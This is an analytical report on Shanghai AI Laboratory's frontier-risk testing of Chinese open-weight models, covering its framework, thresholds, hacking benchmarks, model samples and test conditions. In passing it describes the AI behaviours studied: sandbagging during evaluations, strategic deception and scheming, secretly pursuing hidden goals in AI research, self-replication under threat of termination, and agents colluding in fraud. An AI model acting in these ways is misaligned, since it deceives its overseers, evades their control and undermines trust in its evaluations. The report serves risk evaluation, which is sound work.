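# Shanghai AI Laboratory as an Evaluator of Chinese Open-Weight AI Models

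## What Shanghai AI Laboratory is and what it has published

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed Chinese research institute that builds AI models and tests other developers' models for severe risks. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), here called the 2025 report, covered 18 models, including ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), here called the 2026 report, covered 13 newer models. With Concordia AI, an AI safety research group, the laboratory has also written two editions of a framework for judging how dangerous a model may be before its developer should hold it back.

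Readers usually have to rely on such outside tests because Chinese developers release many strong models and publish little about their dangers. The research firm SemiAnalysis found public safety results for 31 of 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Companies may have run more tests in private. SemiAnalysis counted even a toxicity or privacy test as a safety result, but it found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with public results across cyberattacks, biology and loss of human control.

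Other organizations also evaluate Chinese open-weight models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a risk benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The safety company Fangcun AI recently tested DeepSeek's version 4.1, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Concordia AI runs its own monitoring platform. Unlike these organizations, the laboratory develops large models itself, which matters for trust.

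### The institute and its people

The laboratory was founded in 2020 and describes itself as a "new-type research institution", a Chinese science policy label that covers organisations with different legal forms. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers, calls it "a key state-backed lab". Safety is only part of its work. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission, the city's science authority, reports on a laboratory programme that brings scientists and AI specialists together on shared research problems.

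Zhou Bowen has directed the laboratory since at least July 2024, when Concordia AI (2024) hosted a forum with him at the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's main annual AI event. By spring 2026 he also chaired a standards group, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The group's vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and CAICT, a state think tank on information technology. At its first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results.

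The laboratory's Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI is responsible for the testing. Zhou's publication page at Tsinghua University credits the 2025 report to that centre and lists him as an author. He is also an author of the 2026 report. The page describes the 2025 report as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but names none, and the claim deserves little weight until one confirms it.

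The laboratory's own models are the Intern series, and it has released weights for many of them. It also maintains OpenCompass, which runs models through standard benchmarks and scores their answers, though it credits the OpenMMLab team with developing the software. The 2025 report first surveys general ability on 12 benchmarks. For most of these, the staff used OpenCompass, taking existing results from its public leaderboard where they could. They also used Inspect AI, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute that suits tasks that require tool use. Neither report's list of tested models includes an Intern model.

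### Open weights, frontier risks and two kinds of test

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from open source in the strict sense, because most developers who publish weights keep the training data and pipeline private. The laboratory's reports use the term more loosely, listing DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models under "Open-Source" in their tables.

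Nobody can reverse an open-weight release. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for abuse, block accounts and withdraw the model, but it can do none of this once people hold their own copies of the weights. They can also train those copies further, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples were enough to undo a model's safety training. Open weights also help testers. Anyone with enough hardware can examine the same weights that the laboratory examined and challenge its findings, whereas an outside researcher testing a hosted model sees only what the provider's interface allows.

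Some developers now release models in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. For the laboratory's two reports, by contrast, staff chose from models that were already available before each round of testing closed. A bad result for an open-weight model could therefore warn users and inform the next release, but it could not stop people from downloading that model.

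Shanghai AI Lab uses "frontier risks" to mean high-severity risks from general-purpose AI models. It concentrates on those that could threaten public health, national security or the stability of society, because the harm could escalate quickly and spread widely. One example is self-replication, in which an AI agent (a model that plans and acts through software tools) copies its weights, application code and runtime environment onto another machine without human supervision. These reports do not cover less severe harms, such as a chatbot insulting a customer or getting a tax rule wrong.

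The laboratory's experiments measure a model's capability, its propensity, or both. A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for instance, the model scores points only if it breaks into a server and finds a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A propensity test measures what a model tends to do. The experiment on dishonesty under pressure, for instance, tests whether a model makes statements that contradict its own internal beliefs to get a person to accept them. The experiments on hazardous biology and chemistry measure both what a model knows and how readily it refuses to share it.

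The distinction between capabilities and propensities matters for open-weight models because refusal is learned, and someone with a copy of the weights may be able to train it away without removing the underlying knowledge. A high refusal rate is therefore a reason to expect that ordinary users won't get harmful answers, but it is weak evidence that a determined attacker won't. Propensities can also distort capability tests. A model that deliberately underperforms during an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging, will appear less capable than it is. The 2025 report includes an experiment on sandbagging.

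### The documents in order

The laboratory's publications fall into two series with confusingly similar names. The Framework sets out the method and thresholds, and the "in Practice" reports apply the method to actual models.

| Date | Document | Who wrote it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Framework 1.0 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Method and thresholds, for four broad categories of risk |
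| July 2025 | The 2025 report (version 1.0) | Shanghai AI Lab | Tests of 18 models in seven risk areas |
| February 2026 | The 2026 report (version 1.5) | Liu and colleagues | Tests of 13 newer models in five of those areas, plus countermeasures |
| July 2026 | Framework 2.0 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Revised method and thresholds |
| November 2026 | Companion to Framework 2.0 for open-weight models | Tse and colleagues, at Concordia AI and Z.AI | How the method changes when a developer gives up control of the weights |

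Framework 1.0 came out around WAIC 2025, which ran from 26 to 28 July according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The framework's core is the E-T-C analysis, which describes a threat in terms of the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. The two organisations use these descriptions to derive red lines, which mark outcomes they judge intolerable, and yellow lines, which serve as early warnings.

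The first test report appeared at almost the same time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) submitted it on 22 July and revised it four days later. Testing had ended on 10 July, 12 days before submission, which left little time for outsiders to check the final results. The gap was only slightly longer for the 2026 report, which is dated 15 February and covers testing that ended on 31 January. Fast publication is useful because models become outdated within months, but both documents are best read as technical reports that were released quickly.

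The seven areas of the 2025 report are these:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research and development, where a model that helps to build AI appears to share its developers' goal while secretly pursuing another
- self-replication
- collusion, which the laboratory studied through groups of AI agents that commit fraud together

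The tests cover three of the Framework's four categories: misuse, loss of control and systemic risk. They leave out the fourth, accidents, which includes harm from a model that fails at its job, so they don't show whether a Chinese model is dependable enough for a hospital or a power company. The laboratory also ran experiments on collusion but assigned it no risk zone.

The 2026 report is a narrower, more detailed update. Liu and colleagues attribute the update to stronger models, the spread of autonomous agents, newly recognised types of risk, and the growing use of open models. By late 2025, open models accounted for about a third of the tokens (the chunks of text that models process) used on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. The team added 17 more complex scenarios to PACEbench, a benchmark of autonomous hacking that now has 32 environments. They also added experiments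 on how far language models can shift one another's opinions and on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a small amount of flawed data becomes dishonest well beyond the subject of that data. For AI research and development, they studied "misevolution", where an agent picks up unsafe habits as it expands its memory and tools, and observed OpenClaw agents interacting on Moltbook, an online community for AI agents. Agents in the self-replication tests now also face the threat of termination.

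The update also proposes countermeasures, so the laboratory is promoting remedies for risk as well as measuring it. One sets an attacking AI against a defending one so that the defender learns to repair weaknesses. Another trains models to resist manipulation. Liu and colleagues, who developed this method, report that in their own tests it cut shifts of opinion by up to 62.36% without loss of general ability.

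The 2026 report includes no new tests for biology, chemistry or collusion, although its overview table still lists the earlier experiments and uses colour to mark the new ones. The gap matters most for biology and chemistry, where the laboratory could not rule out in 2025 that most models belonged in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards. Its published evidence in those two fields still covers only models from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

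Framework 2.0 followed in July 2026. Tse and colleagues describe six stages in sequence: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. The framework specifies red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical safety, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. Many of its safeguards, such as user checks and input and output filtering, assume that the developer still controls access to the model. The companion document was written because that assumption fails for open weights.

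Version 1.5 still appears to be the laboratory's latest test report. Tse and colleagues, writing in November 2026, cite only the 2025 edition. If nothing newer exists, the laboratory has not yet published results under the revised thresholds, and its findings do not cover GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek 4.1.

Framework 2.0 also shares a version number with a government document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* describes the government document, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025. The laboratory's tests do not use it, but Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, praised it as a "major leap" in a commentary on the website of China's internet regulator.

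### Concordia AI's part

Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse founded and runs the organization, which has bases in Beijing and Singapore. Concordia AI is a full co-author of both editions of the Framework.

Concordia AI's role in the tests is less clear. The title page of the 2025 report names only the laboratory, but AI Frontiers attributes the risk analysis to both organisations, and the list of authors includes Yawen Duan, who has worked at Concordia AI. The 2026 report has 21 authors, all listed under the laboratory's name. They do not include Duan or any of the five Concordia AI contributors to the open-weight companion. This evidence suggests that Concordia AI helped write the rules and had some part in the first round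 of testing, and that the laboratory carried out the second round alone.

Concordia AI also evaluates models separately, on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It launched version 2.0 on 19 July 2026, according to its *AI Safety in China*. When the platform and the laboratory agree about a model, that is some evidence, but weaker than if Concordia AI and the laboratory had not worked out their thresholds together. Concordia AI also has a working relationship with a developer, Z.AI. They wrote the open-weight companion together, and Z.AI's GLM-4.7 is one of the 13 models in the 2026 report.

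## How the framework turns test results into risk zones

For the 2025 report, Shanghai AI Lab staff first chose a risk and described how it could lead to harm. They then set a red line and a yellow line, ran tests and placed the models in zones. Under the framework, a developer can deploy a green-zone model routinely but should keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. A developer with a red-zone model should suspend its development, its deployment or both until the risk has come down. These rules are advisory because the laboratory has no power to enforce them.

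### From a threat to a threshold

The E-T-C analysis comes before any testing. It is based on the idea that a capability becomes dangerous only in combination with a setting and a source of harm. For example, a model that can write working attack code poses little threat on an isolated research machine, but a much greater one when a criminal group runs it across a network of hijacked computers.

The laboratory uses such combinations to define both lines. Each yellow line describes a concrete scenario that could help cause a red-line outcome. To test a model against a yellow line, the staff still have to choose a task that stands in for the scenario and then a score that counts as a warning.

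The meanings of the three dimensions vary. For cyber offence in general, Shanghai AI Lab lists criminal infrastructure, large botnets and secret state operations under "environment". When it describes individual hacking experiments, "environment" means the test setup, such as an isolated software container in which the model works. For biology, "environment" covers four kinds of attacker, from novices with equipment at home to groups with hundreds of researchers, while "threat source" covers what those attackers might do, such as recreating a known pathogen or designing a new one.

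The analysis is still useful despite these differences, because it makes evaluators consider who might attack and with what resources. But at this stage it produces a description, with numbers introduced later, and two careful teams could describe the same threat differently.

### Cyber offence, step by step

Cyber offence is a good example because the laboratory published numerical thresholds for it as well as a description of the threat. It distinguished the danger of "uplift", in which AI helps a human attacker work faster or attempt attacks beyond their own skill, from that of "autonomy", in which the AI carries out the attack itself, from scouting a network to reaching the target.

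For uplift, the laboratory imagined a semi-skilled attacker who uses an AI agent to exploit known weaknesses. It tested models on CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. The agent works on a Linux machine with hacking tools. It issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next.

For autonomy, the imagined attacker is an AI agent that needs little human guidance. The test was PACEbench, which had 15 scenarios at the time. In nine, the agent attacks a single known vulnerability. In three, it faces several machines at once, sometimes including secure ones. In one, it must carry out a full chain of attack, using each break-in to reach the next machine. In the last two, a firewall inspects the agent's traffic before it reaches the target.

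The laboratory turned each CyBench result into a "safety score" by subtracting the success rate from 1, so a model that solved a quarter of the challenges scored 0.75. The PACEbench figures below use the same conversion.

| | CyBench (uplift) | PACEbench (autonomy) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score below which a model turns yellow | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Lowest score of any model | 0.75 (DeepSeek-R1-0528) | 0.583 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
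| Lowest score of a Chinese model | 0.75 (DeepSeek-R1-0528) | 0.867 (DeepSeek-R1-0528) |
| Resulting zone for all models | Green | Green |

Anyone can repeat this last step using the published scores. DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved 10 of the 40 CyBench challenges and would have needed to solve 17 to fall below the line.

The thresholds are a matter of judgement. Shanghai AI Lab writes that it based them on its own test results, so it set them after seeing how the models scored. It doesn't explain why an attacker becomes markedly more dangerous with a model that solves 40% of the challenges than with one that solves 30%. The laboratory calls the thresholds a preliminary reference, which seems right. They can help readers notice when a new model hacks much better than older ones, but they are a poor guide to how much damage it could do.

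The PACEbench score also depends on the laboratory's judgement of how much each type of scenario should count. Single vulnerabilities make up 30% of the total, groups of machines 20%, the full chain 20% and the firewalls 30%. No model completed the full chain, the scenario closest to the end-to-end attack that is central to the autonomy threat. Completing it would have raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success score from 0.417 to 0.617 and moved it into the yellow zone. DeepSeek-R1-0528 would have risen only from 0.133 to 0.333, still well inside the green zone. So a model could carry out a complete attack in this test without triggering the warning. A rule that placed any model that completes the full chain in at least the yellow zone would fix this.

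The uplift threat also involves a person and an AI working together, but in CyBench the agent works alone. Its score could understate the danger if a human could help it whenever it got stuck, or overstate the danger if the model solves only challenges that a semi-skilled attacker could have solved without it. To measure uplift directly, the laboratory would have to compare people who have the model with people who don't.

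The green rating for cyber offence is best read as showing only that two benchmarks did not trigger a warning. In its summary, Shanghai AI Lab states that no evaluated model crosses the yellow line. In the detailed conclusions, it confirms that every model stayed within both thresholds, but adds that it cannot rule out that frontier models have crossed the yellow lines. As a precaution, it recommends extra safeguards for models near the thresholds. The scores alone don't explain this caution, which probably reflects the limits that the laboratory lists next. Real networks are messier than test ones, and the staff had no time to test malware generation or advanced social engineering.

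The written conclusions give CyBench success rates of 25% for DeepSeek-V3-0324 and 7.5% for DeepSeek-R1, but the results table gives 10% and 25%. The table fits the laboratory's argument that reasoning models are better at hacking, so the text is almost certainly wrong. The PACEbench threshold needs recalibrating for later editions, because the laboratory set it on 15 scenarios and the benchmark has since grown to 32. A safety score of 0.5 on the larger version doesn't mean what it meant in 2025.

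### Verdicts without a number

The framework sets no test score for its cyber offence red line, the point at which an AI system could cause real-world destruction through cyberattacks. Shanghai AI Lab considers current benchmarks too narrow and unrealistic to show whether a system has reached that point. It calls for tests in detailed simulations of critical infrastructure and wants security professionals to make the final judgement.

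For cyber offence, the laboratory inferred its headline finding that no model crossed a red line from the yellow-line results, without running a red-line test. It reasonably assumed that a model that hasn't reached the early-warning threshold hasn't reached the catastrophic one either. This inference depends on the yellow line being in the right place.

The yellow line can also depend heavily on judgement, as it does in biology. The laboratory described six stages at which a model might help an attacker, from the first idea for a weapon to amplifying the effects of its release. It acknowledged that the most direct measurement would be to study how much AI improves people's performance, but used automated question sets as a substitute. In one of these sets, BioLP-Bench, the model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail. Human experts find it 38.4% of the time. OpenAI's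 o4-mini scored 45.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.6%, while every other model scored below the experts.

Two models beat the experts on this test, and only those two would have been rated yellow if that result had decided the rating. Shanghai AI Lab instead expressed doubt about most models and said that firmer claims would need more detailed threat modelling. Its conclusion also drew on tests of hazardous knowledge and of refusals, but it remains an expert judgement on a mixed body of evidence.

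The burden of proof therefore differs between risk areas. In cyber offence, a model counts as green until its score falls below a line. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory treats yellow as possible until the evidence rules it out. This caution makes sense where a mistake could start an epidemic, but it means readers can't compare colours across areas. A model rated green for cyber offence and possibly yellow for biology isn't necessarily more dangerous in biology.

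The laboratory doesn't assign collusion a zone because it classes collusion as a systemic risk and argues that the relationship between a model's capability and its risk isn't enough to assess such a risk. This is sensible because a group of agents may behave in ways that tests of one model don't reveal.

The 2026 report makes it harder to track models' risk zones over time. Its overview table has no column for zones, and its abstract and introduction describe findings and countermeasures without giving each model's zone. Readers have to go through the individual experiments to find out whether Chinese models have moved closer to a threshold.

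### What the AI-45° Law contributes

Both test reports cite the "AI-45° Law" as a guide. Yang and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and its central idea is that safety should advance in step with capability. On a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, a developer who kept the two in balance would move up along a 45-degree diagonal.

Shanghai AI Lab's charts plot capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. For cyber offence, the capability score gives equal weight to general benchmarks and tests of security knowledge. But the thresholds of 0.6 and 0.5 apply only to the safety score, so a weak model and a strong model with the same safety score land in the same zone, even if safety lags behind capability only in the strong one.

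The law would be hard to apply to hacking because the safety score there is the failure rate. A model can raise it only by solving fewer challenges, either because it lacks the skill or because it refuses to try. The laboratory did use the comparison to describe a trend, finding that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion had gradually declined in newly released models, the opposite of the law's recommendation. That is a useful warning about the direction of the industry, but it doesn't change any model's zone, and the cyber zones don't depend on the law.

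### Framework 2.0 and weights that nobody can recall

Framework 2.0 keeps the red and yellow lines, according to Tse and colleagues. Its safeguards for the yellow zone include user checks, filtering and oversight of where and how people deploy a model. Under the framework, developers should also set up risk committees, review boards and clear lines of accountability. In the companion document for open weights, Tse and colleagues add a fourth dimension to the three that the laboratory used in 2025.

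The yellow-zone safeguards fail once a model's weights are public, and this problem was already apparent in the first results. In 2025 the laboratory placed most of the 18 models in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, where the framework calls for controlled deployment. Only five of the 18 were proprietary, so at least five of the yellow-zone models were open-weight, and anyone could already download them.

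The problem is likely to grow as models improve. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that several models had crossed a key threshold on its own monitoring platform.

Tse and colleagues respond by moving the decision to the period before release and making it stricter. They reason through the original three dimensions in turn:

- **Environment:** a developer can't know where people will run the weights, so the same capability is more likely to lead to misuse that nobody stops.
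- **Threat source:** a release reaches everyone at once, from ordinary users to teams with a developer's own resources. An expert team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then run without any special skill.
- **Capability:** evaluators should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), not just how the model behaves on the day of release.

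They therefore conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a risk threshold at a lower measured capability than a proprietary one. A model that would be green if it were available only through its company's own interface could be yellow if its weights can be downloaded.

The fourth dimension is societal resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm from AI. It comes from things like good cybersecurity, a public that can recognise manipulation, and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. A release crosses the threshold when the danger from the other three dimensions exceeds what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to release one year could therefore become acceptable a few years later, once defences have improved.

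The zones change to match. In the green zone, a developer may publish the full weights, but only if the risk stays acceptable for modified versions, including those with their safeguards removed. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving access to approved researchers first or by hosting the model while deciding whether to release the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, Tse and colleagues can only rely on others in the wider ecosystem to act. Elsewhere they suggest that model-hosting sites could check users' identities and monitor use, though they concede that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

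Staged release solves the yellow-zone problem in principle. If controlled deployment is impossible after full release, a yellow model should not be fully released yet. But staging only delays the developer's loss of control unless the time between stages is put to use, for example by testers finding flaws that the developer can fix or by defenders preparing.

The answer covers misuse and accidents but not loss of control or systemic risks. Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open weights make these worse than proprietary release does. That is debatable for self-replication, where the laboratory found some reasoning models in the yellow zone. An agent built on an open-weight model can download its own weights from a public site instead of having to steal them from a company's servers.

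### Whether anyone could apply the open-weight rules

In the cyber example, DeepSeek-R1-0528 had a safety score of 0.75 on CyBench, and the yellow line was 0.6. A stricter trigger for open weights would put the line somewhere above 0.6. At 0.7, the model would stay green and DeepSeek could publish the weights. At 0.8, the model would turn yellow and DeepSeek would have to delay releasing the weights. Tse and colleagues tell developers which way to move the line, but give no figure, range or formula for how far.

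The instruction to test for the worst case has a similar gap. The framework's best-equipped attacker has data, expertise and computing power comparable to the developer's own. Such a team could add a great deal to a strong model's capabilities, so the test result would depend heavily on how much fine-tuning the evaluators did. Evaluators may also count the same risk twice if they test a model after hostile fine-tuning and then apply a stricter threshold because people might fine-tune it. A workable standard would state which version of the model each threshold applies to.

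Resilience is the least precise of the four dimensions. Tse and colleagues list factors that contribute to it but give no scale, and they recommend a "holistic judgment" across all four dimensions rather than a separate test for each. It also isn't clear whose resilience counts. They refer to the society that receives the model, but people can download it anywhere, including in countries with weak cyber defences and no DNA screening. A limit based on the least prepared country would allow the release of very few strong models, while one based on the developer's home country would leave less prepared countries exposed to the risk.

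The dimension can also favour release. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights strengthen resilience by giving defenders tools they can adapt and run themselves. They accept that this lowers the overall risk only if defences improve faster than attackers do. But a developer that wants to publish could argue that the expected benefit to defenders puts its model below the threshold, and nobody could check the claim until after the release. Z.AI, one of the two organisations that wrote the document, faces this choice with its own models.

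Tse and colleagues also want testing to be stricter the more capable a model is relative to the best proprietary ones. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that matches them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs lighter checks. The reasoning is sound for a single release, since a model adds little risk if it offers attackers nothing new. Over time, though, each proprietary advance would reduce the testing required of open-weight developers some distance behind, even as the absolute level of danger rose. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can add up and recommend periodic reviews, but they don't say how much accumulated risk should stop the next release.

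The framework allows different organisations to reach different conclusions about the same model, because tolerance for risk varies. This is realistic, but it means that one developer could publish the model's weights and another withhold them, even if both followed the framework faithfully.

Several of the document's demands are still concrete enough for outsiders to check. A developer can attack its own safeguards before release and publish the results, judge the model by its most dangerous modified version, repeat the tests whenever it changes the training data, the tools or the form of release, and publish the weights last. Tse and colleagues also point to filtering hazardous material out of the training data, which doesn't depend on later control. They cite studies in which models trained this way resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models that developers had patched afterwards,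 although an attacker can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

To turn the rest into a usable rule, the laboratory or a developer would have to set a numerical margin for each benchmark and a budget for the fine-tuning attack. Whoever sets them should publish both before testing, so that the models' scores can't influence the threshold.

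## Which models were tested and under what conditions

Shanghai AI Lab's testers left out models that people use and ran models in a way that hid what they can do. Even a well-chosen threshold is little help when testing has either problem.

### The two samples

For the 2025 report, Shanghai AI Lab chose 18 models that were available before testing ended on 10 July 2025. Thirteen were open-weight. Eight were Chinese, with two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba, the maker of Qwen. The main list for the 2026 report has 13 models. Eight are Chinese, and six of those are open-weight. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters and "(P)" marks a proprietary model.

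| Developer | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3-0324, R1-0528 | none |
| Alibaba | Qwen-2.5 (7B, 32B, 72B), QwQ-32B, Qwen-3 (8B, 32B) | Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507, Qwen3-Max (P) |
| Moonshot AI | none | Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | none | GLM-4.7 |
| MiniMax | none | MiniMax-M2.1 |
| ByteDance | none | Seed-OSS-36B, Doubao-Seed-1.8 (P) |
| Tencent | none | Hunyuan-A13B |
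| Meta | Llama-3.1 (8B, 70B, 405B), Llama-3.3-70B | none |
| Mistral AI | Mistral-Small-3.1 | none |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash (P) | Gemma-3-27B, Gemini 3 Pro (P) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (P), o4-mini (P) | GPT-5.2 (P) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (P), Claude Sonnet 4 (P) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (P) |
| xAI | none | Grok 4 (P) |

In both rounds the staff wanted a range of sizes, a mix of open and proprietary models, and several versions from the same family. They also wanted both standard models and reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This selection is better for studying what makes a model risky than for finding out how dangerous the best models are. For example, QwQ-32B is a Qwen-2.5 model with extra training in reasoning, so comparing it with Qwen-2.5-32B shows roughly what the reasoning adds.

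All the Chinese models in the 2025 sample came from two companies. The staff tested Qwen-3 at 8B and 32B but not at 235B, the largest size. They also left out the laboratory's own Intern models, an omission that bears on its independence as an evaluator. Among Western models, they tested OpenAI's small o4-mini instead of the larger o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Claude Opus 4. The Claude choice matters most for biology. Shanghai AI Lab itself notes that Anthropic had put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, partly because of its biological capabilities. The finding that no model crossed a red line is therefore weak evidence about the strongest Western models of that summer.

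The models tested also varied by experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which isn't on the main list, appears in a test of how well models sway another model's vote. The experiment on persuading people is the narrowest, with results for nine models, of which only DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen-2.5-72B are Chinese.

The 2026 sample covers Chinese developers much better, but it includes no DeepSeek model, which is its one large gap. The text introducing the list still names DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, probably because someone carried the sentence over from 2025. Shanghai AI Lab does not explain the omission when it describes how it chose the models.

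The two lists have no model in common. If scores change between editions, readers can't easily tell whether the newer models are riskier or the newer tests are harder. Running two or three of the old models through the new tests would have solved this. The only Western open-weight model on the 2026 list is Gemma-3-27B, which is far smaller than Kimi-K2 (1,000B) or GLM-4.7 (358B). Comparisons between large Chinese open-weight models and Western models therefore mostly involve proprietary Western models.

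By late 2026, the leading Chinese developers had released newer models than the ones the laboratory tested. Z.AI had reached GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek had reached version 4.1, while the laboratory's closest results are for GLM-4.7 and a DeepSeek reasoning model from May 2025. For someone deciding whether to deploy a current DeepSeek model, the laboratory's results are only a record of how earlier models performed.

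### Access, software and attempts

In 2025, the laboratory ran most of the open-weight models on its own machines, using eight Nvidia A100 processors and vLLM, a program for serving language models. It reached the proprietary models through their developers' interfaces, and used outside vendors' interfaces for both DeepSeek models and Llama-3.1-405B. It probably used outside vendors because its own hardware had too little memory. Eight A100s have at most 640 gigabytes, and DeepSeek's 685 billion parameters need about 685 gigabytes even at one byte each.

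The staff therefore tested the most capable Chinese open-weight models in the sample much as they would have tested proprietary ones. In its section on persuasion, Shanghai AI Lab warns that hidden safety layers may affect proprietary models accessed through an interface. Such layers could also have affected the DeepSeek models. If a vendor filtered requests or answers, some of DeepSeek's refusals may have come from a filter that people who download the weights don't have.

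Access also affects what the self-replication test measured. Full self-replication includes copying the model's weights, but an agent whose model runs on another company's servers can copy only the software. This applied to the proprietary models and presumably to DeepSeek's. A successful "replication" by one of these agents therefore shows that it will launch more copies of itself, but not that it can copy its weights.

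The staff ran OpenCompass with its default settings, but they don't mark which general scores came from its public leaderboard, so a reader can't check whether those runs matched their own. They ran CyBench in Inspect AI and built their own agent software for PACEbench. Limits varied a good deal from test to test in 2025:

| Test | Limit on each run | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75 messages | Five, and one success is enough |
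| CyBench (hacking challenges) | 30 messages | One run, with up to three answers |
| PACEbench (autonomous hacking) | 150 steps | Five, and one success is enough |
| Biology and chemistry questions | 4,096 tokens for standard models, no limit for reasoning models | One, or three for tasks on molecular cloning |
| Self-replication | Not stated as a fixed number | Ten, with success reported as a rate |

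The number of attempts can greatly change a result. If a model has a 25% chance of solving a challenge on each independent run, its chance of at least one success in five runs is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. An attacker can usually try again, so the five-attempt rule is closer to real misuse. CyBench's three answers are not equivalent to three runs, because the agent submits all of them within the same conversation.

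The laboratory ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-32B with reasoning on and off, but reports results for Claude Sonnet 4 only with reasoning off, which probably lowered its performance. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 30.0% to 60.0% and Qwen-3-32B's from 33.3% to 76.7%. Comparing DeepSeek-R1-0528, which always reasons, with Sonnet 4 without reasoning makes the DeepSeek model look more capable relative to Sonnet 4, and may also make it look riskier.

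### Matching models before comparing risk

In the hacking tests, a model's safety score is its failure rate, so weaker models score as safer. Llama-3.1-8B got a perfect safety score because it was too weak to solve any CyBench challenge. Comparisons of risk between Chinese and Western models should therefore use models of similar ability. Otherwise, readers may mistake a difference in skill for a difference in safety.

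The laboratory's general scores make this possible for 2025. To combine benchmarks, it rescales each one so that the weakest result in the sample becomes 0 and the strongest becomes 1:

rescaled score = (model's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

It then averages the rescaled scores. Where it also tested knowledge of the risk area, as in cyber offence, this average makes up half of the capability score and the knowledge tests make up the other half. The last row below gives the average for the 11 benchmarks in the published results table (the laboratory counts 12). The other rows are percentages. MMLU-Pro tests academic knowledge, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests how exactly a model follows instructions.

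| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning off | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 71.3 | 71.2 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 83.6 | 80.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.0 | 50.0 | 69.7 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.2 | 40.0 | 79.8 | 75.5 | 83.8 | 80.2 |
| IFEval | 83.0 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 91.1 |
| GAIA | 24.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 52.7 | 50.3 | 36.4 |
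| Average of 11, rescaled | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B are the most closely matched pair. They are almost the same size, both have open weights, and neither is a reasoning model. Their overall averages are close. Qwen leads on LiveCodeBench, while Llama is slightly ahead on the other two programming tests.

DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Claude Sonnet 4 score similarly on knowledge and on the overall average, but Claude's GAIA score is more than twice as high. GAIA tasks require a model to browse, handle files and run code over many steps, which is close to what a hacking agent has to do. Claude Sonnet 4 also solved more of the hacking challenges, and much of that lead could come from its skill with tools. The pair is therefore a poor choice for comparing autonomous hacking, though it is suitable for comparing answers to written biology questions, which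 don't require tools.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the closest Western match to DeepSeek-R1-0528 in the sample. Their averages differ by 0.03, and they are close on mathematics, programming and knowledge. R1 is ahead on GAIA and behind on following instructions, so even this match is rough.

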